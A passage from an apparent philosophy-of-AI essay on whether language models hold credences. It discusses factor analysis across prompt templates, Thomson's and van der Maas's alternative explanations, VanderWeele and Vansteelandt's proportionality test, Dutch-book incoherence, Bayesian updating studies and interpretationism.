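To find out what the component was, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer again as a typical human would. The models then disagreed with one another less on many questions. A score that gave more weight to questions with larger drops in disagreement correlated .86 with the component. Human raters judged what 289 of the questions were about. Questions about inner life tended to fall at one end of the component and socially desirable statements at the other.

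The component therefore seems to reflect both how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and how far it gives socially desirable answers. But this explanation is incomplete, since six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how questions correlated with the component.

One of the questionnaires asks about "gavagai", a made-up word. Its first factor accounted for 27.9% of the variance in the answers, compared with 19.0% for a standard self-esteem questionnaire and 20.1% for one on the need for cognition. Each estimate comes from only about 40 models, so the differences may not mean much, but the models' answers had a common structure even when there was no trait to measure.

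The study's scoring method may have made the component look stronger. It took each score from the strongest dimension in the models' own answers rather than from the published scoring key, and this favours any tendency that dominates many questionnaires at once. Each row of the data is a model, so the 47.1% doesn't measure how one model's answers vary across propositions. The study does show that a large common component can appear in answers to validated questionnaires even though none of them is meant to measure it.

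For propositions, the corresponding habit might be to affirm whatever sounds respectable. We could test for this by offering the model a choice that doesn't involve affirming anything, such as one between an option that pays if Lake Baikal is deeper and an option that pays if Lake Tanganyika is, presented in random order. If the factor from T1 to T4 predicts these choices, a habit of affirming sentences doesn't fully explain the result. A preference for the more famous lake still could, so the test needs many pairs in which the less famous item is the right choice.

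### Overlapping causes and mutual influence

A factor can also appear when nothing in the model corresponds to it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman's general factor of intelligence in 1916. He showed that if each test draws on a random selection from the same pool of many small, unrelated causes, the tests will correlate as though they shared a single factor.

Imagine 100 unrelated considerations that could affect how a language model answers, such as remembered facts or associations between words. T1 adds up 81 of them, T2 adds up 64, T3 49 and T4 36. If the selections are random, T1 and T2 have about 52 considerations in common. With equally important considerations, their correlation is

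$$\frac{52}{\sqrt{81 \times 64}} = .72$$

The other pairs work the same way, so we get all the correlations of the running example, with loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6, even though no single quantity feeds into all four answers.

The sum of all 100 considerations correlates .9, .8, .7 and .6 with the four templates, and an analyst could calculate it and call it the model's credence. But in Thomson's scheme the model never computes this sum, and none of its answers depend on it.

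Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities could also correlate because they help one another develop. Answers under different templates could affect one another in the same way. Suppose four templates start with uncorrelated values of equal variance, and the final answer under each is its own starting value plus half of each of the other three starting values. Every pair of final answers then correlates at .86, and a one-factor model fits perfectly.

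This kind of influence is easy to produce by accident. If all the templates appear in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and repeat them. Separate conversations prevent that, but they don't rule out influence during training. For example, a developer might have trained the model to state percentages that match its token probabilities.

### From differences between propositions to changes in one

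Analyzing one language model at a time avoids mistaking differences between models for the structure of a single model, but the factor still describes differences between propositions. A credence is supposed to explain what happens with a single proposition, such as why several answers about Lake Baikal change together when the model gets new information.

Psychologists have debated the same inference about people. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a latent variable that accounts for differences between people needn't describe any process within a person. Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that only data from an individual can establish the structure of that individual's changes.

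Suppose T1 responds to everything in the prompt, but the percentage under T3 depends only on an impression of the topic that the model formed in training. The two could still correlate .63 across propositions, because the impression is usually about right. If we put a measurement of both lakes in the prompt, T1 would change and T3 wouldn't. T3's loading would correctly describe the original data but poorly predict how T3 responds to evidence.

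Smolin and Wilder's experiment with shared reasoning gives some evidence about changes within a case. Sharing a piece of reasoning usually made answers about the same case better predictors of one another, so the agreement doesn't come only from differences between cases. However, sharing reasoning also puts the same extra text in front of every prompt, and the answers may respond to that text as they do to other evidence. The results also don't show whether the answers moved by the amounts their loadings imply.

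### The proportionality test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derive a test of those amounts. Suppose the answers $x_1$ and $x_2$ have loadings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and some other variable $Z$ is related to them only through the factor. If $Z$ goes from $z^*$ to $z$, the average value of the factor changes by some amount $d$. The average answers must then change by $\lambda_1 d$ and $\lambda_2 d$, so

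$$\frac{E(x_1 \mid z) - E(x_1 \mid z^*)}{\lambda_1} = \frac{E(x_2 \mid z) - E(x_2 \mid z^*)}{\lambda_2}$$

We never observe $d$, but it has to be the same for both templates.

For prompts, $Z$ can be a piece of evidence that we add to some conversations but not others. If two templates have unstandardized loadings of 1.0 and 0.6, evidence that moves the first by 1.0 log-odds should move the second by 0.6. If both probabilities start at .60, the first should rise to .80 and the second to .73. If the second template doesn't move, or moves as far as the first, the structural model is wrong even if it fits the original correlations perfectly.

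The equation must hold for any variable $Z$ that is related to the answers only through the factor, not just for an experimental treatment. $Z$ can be the topic of the proposition, so a template whose intercept differs between medicine and history also fails the test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire that researchers usually treat as measuring one thing. Its statements were related to later mortality in ways that didn't match their loadings, which was strong evidence against the structural model.

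The test can also detect Thomson's overlapping causes. In his scheme, a fact that changes one consideration moves only the templates that use that consideration. Averaging over many facts would hide this pattern, because T1 uses more considerations than T4 and would move further on average, in proportion to its loading. Analysts therefore need to examine each fact separately, with enough repetitions to distinguish a real difference from noise.

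We can sometimes test for a single factor without estimating loadings. If one latent variable underlies two answers, the ratio of their changes should be the same for every kind of evidence. Llama 3.1 8B clearly violated this in the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, where its continuation followed a record of tosses but not a reported probability, while its estimate followed the reported probability but not the tosses. No pair of loadings on a single factor can produce both results.

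A failure can also have mundane causes. T4 can't go above its top label, so strong evidence will move it too little even if the structural model is otherwise right. A change of wording might also change what the same evidence means. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that rejecting the model doesn't show which alternative is correct.

Passing the test would be good evidence that the answers respond to evidence through a common factor, but it wouldn't show that this factor is a credence. If the factor were familiarity, any text that made a proposition more familiar could shift the answers to all the templates in proportion to their loadings. We can check for this by comparing two additions to the prompt. One gives the depths of the lakes, about 1,640 metres for Baikal and 1,470 for Tanganyika, and the other repeats the proposition several times without adding information. A credence should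 respond strongly to the depths and little, if at all, to the repetition.

### One factor doesn't make the answers coherent

Even a factor that passes these tests may not behave like a probability. Suppose a language model's log-odds for a proposition A are 0.8. Its log-odds for not-A should be −0.8, but the template for negations adds a constant 1.0, which makes them 0.2. The probabilities are then .69 and .55, and they add up to 1.24. The same constant has these effects on other propositions:

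| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for A | −2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Log-odds for not-A | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Probability of A | .12 | .50 | .69 | .95 |
| Probability of not-A | .95 | .73 | .55 | .12 |
| Sum | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.07 |

Across propositions, the two sets of log-odds have a correlation of −1, or +1 after we reverse the sign of one set. A one-factor model fits exactly and treats the constant as an intercept. But we can't tell from the data which template is biased. The credence in A is .69 if the question about A is accurate, and .45 if the question about not-A is accurate.

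Other kinds of incoherence can't appear in the factor model, because it restricts how templates are related but not how claims are related. Every template might give a higher probability to "Lake Baikal is deeper and older than Lake Tanganyika" than to "Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika". These probabilities would be incoherent, because the first claim can't be true unless the second is. A single factor could still fit them perfectly, with a higher value for the first claim.

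Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for such violations with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives two outcomes probabilities of .6 and .5, and exactly one of them must occur, someone could sell it a ticket on each for $1.10 in total. Only the ticket on the outcome that occurs would pay $1, so the model would lose $0.10 either way. On forecasting questions, they tested whether the probabilities of all the outcomes added up to 1, whether a broader event was at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether different descriptions of the same event got the same probability.

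When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting common representation that would keep their answers consistent across conversations.

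Incoherence is common across separate conversations, which a factor analysis needs. This makes it harder to attribute a credence to the model itself and not just to one conversation, since the coherence within a conversation may come from the model adjusting each answer to the ones before it. However, probabilities that should sum to 1 allow a Dutch book if they miss by any amount, so the number of violations doesn't measure their size. Small random differences between answers could account for some of the violations.

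Probabilities should also change coherently. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule, a distance they call the *information processing gap*. Filbry and colleagues describe the method as comparing a model's updated probabilities for four hypotheses with those implied by its own initial probabilities and estimates of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

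Suppose, for example, that a model assigns each of two hypotheses a probability of .5, and gives the evidence a probability of .8 under the first and .4 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis given the evidence should be .8/(.8 + .4) = .67. If the model gives .80 instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, whether or not the first hypothesis is true.

Models made nearly Bayesian updates when given evidence in some ways, but seemed to rely on a learned heuristic when given it in others. The heuristic updates often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in some respects, so calculating correctly from it gives worse results. The models' stated probabilities may instead be poor measurements of whatever guides their updates. In either case, a gap between a model's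 updated answer and the Bayesian calculation doesn't show that the updated answer is the faulty one.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) reports that models' probabilities were often better before they received extra information than afterwards. This is compatible with the finding about heuristics, because that study compared two methods of updating, while this one compared updating with not updating.

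Models seem to be more consistent with Bayes' rule when they are larger and when they use reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a correlation of .906 between a measure of consistency and the logarithm of the number of parameters. Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions and compared their updated probabilities with those implied by their own judgments of each answer. All five models drifted from Bayes' rule without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning.

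In the same study, reasoning models could calculate almost exact answers in an invented world of proteins, where the prompt supplied every probability. This is weaker evidence of belief, since the models only had to apply a formula. The game of twenty questions tests belief more directly because the probabilities came from the models.

Exact coherence would be too strict a condition for having credences. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves when they turn vague beliefs into numbers or actions, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in probabilities estimated from models' internal activations, and proposes using the formal theory as a standard that models depart from to different degrees. That seems sensible, but then "the model has a credence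 of .7" could describe a model well for some purposes and poorly for others.

### Is successful prediction enough?

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. On this view, many of these objections set too high a standard for belief. Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, which they take from Goldstein and Lederman, but don't commit to it as a theory of what belief is.

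Interpretationism deals well with the competent reader. For an interpretationist, a model has a belief if it follows the evidence in its reports, decisions and bets, even if other models would have the same belief. Thomson's objection is also less serious on this view, because no part of the model has to compute the sum of the considerations as long as we can predict the model's behaviour as though it acted on that sum.

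The proportionality test still matters to an interpretationist. If new evidence moves the stated probability but not the bets, the hypothesis that the model has a single credence makes false predictions. The distinction between differences across propositions and changes within one proposition also matters, because a factor that only predicts which propositions get high answers leaves out much of what we use beliefs to predict.

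Response habits are a harder case. Plisiecki and colleagues' component helps predict answers to dozens of questionnaires, but this doesn't make it a belief, because we can make those predictions without assuming that the model acts rationally on any belief. But if a model also bets on whatever sounds familiar, across many kinds of bets, an interpretationist might have to accept that it believes familiar claims more strongly, and that what looked like a contaminant is one of the causes of its beliefs.

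Incoherent probabilities are a problem for the assumption that the language model is rational. If it assigns .69 to A and .55 to not-A, and buys $1 tickets on both at those prices, it is certain to lose 24 cents. We can predict this incoherence by adding an intercept, but each such correction makes the language model look less like a rational agent with a credence and more like a system with a known set of quirks. The interpretationist definition doesn't specify how many quirks are too many.

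In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent*, models stated probabilities for questions from a prediction market and then could bet on them. They often didn't even bet in the direction their stated probabilities implied. The hypothesis that those models have a single credence therefore does badly by interpretationist standards. It does much better for the strongest models in the sixteen-prompt study, even on unseen framings and domains.

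What successful prediction can show also depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist interpretation, where credences are real psychological states that help cause behaviour, from a behaviourist one common in economics, where they are formal constructs derived from choices. For a behaviourist, a latent variable that predicts choices in the right way is a credence. A mentalist also needs the structural claim, which behavioural tests can refute but can't confirm. Confirming it would probably require finding a state inside the model and showing that changing it changes the model's reports and bets together. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires such a state, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.
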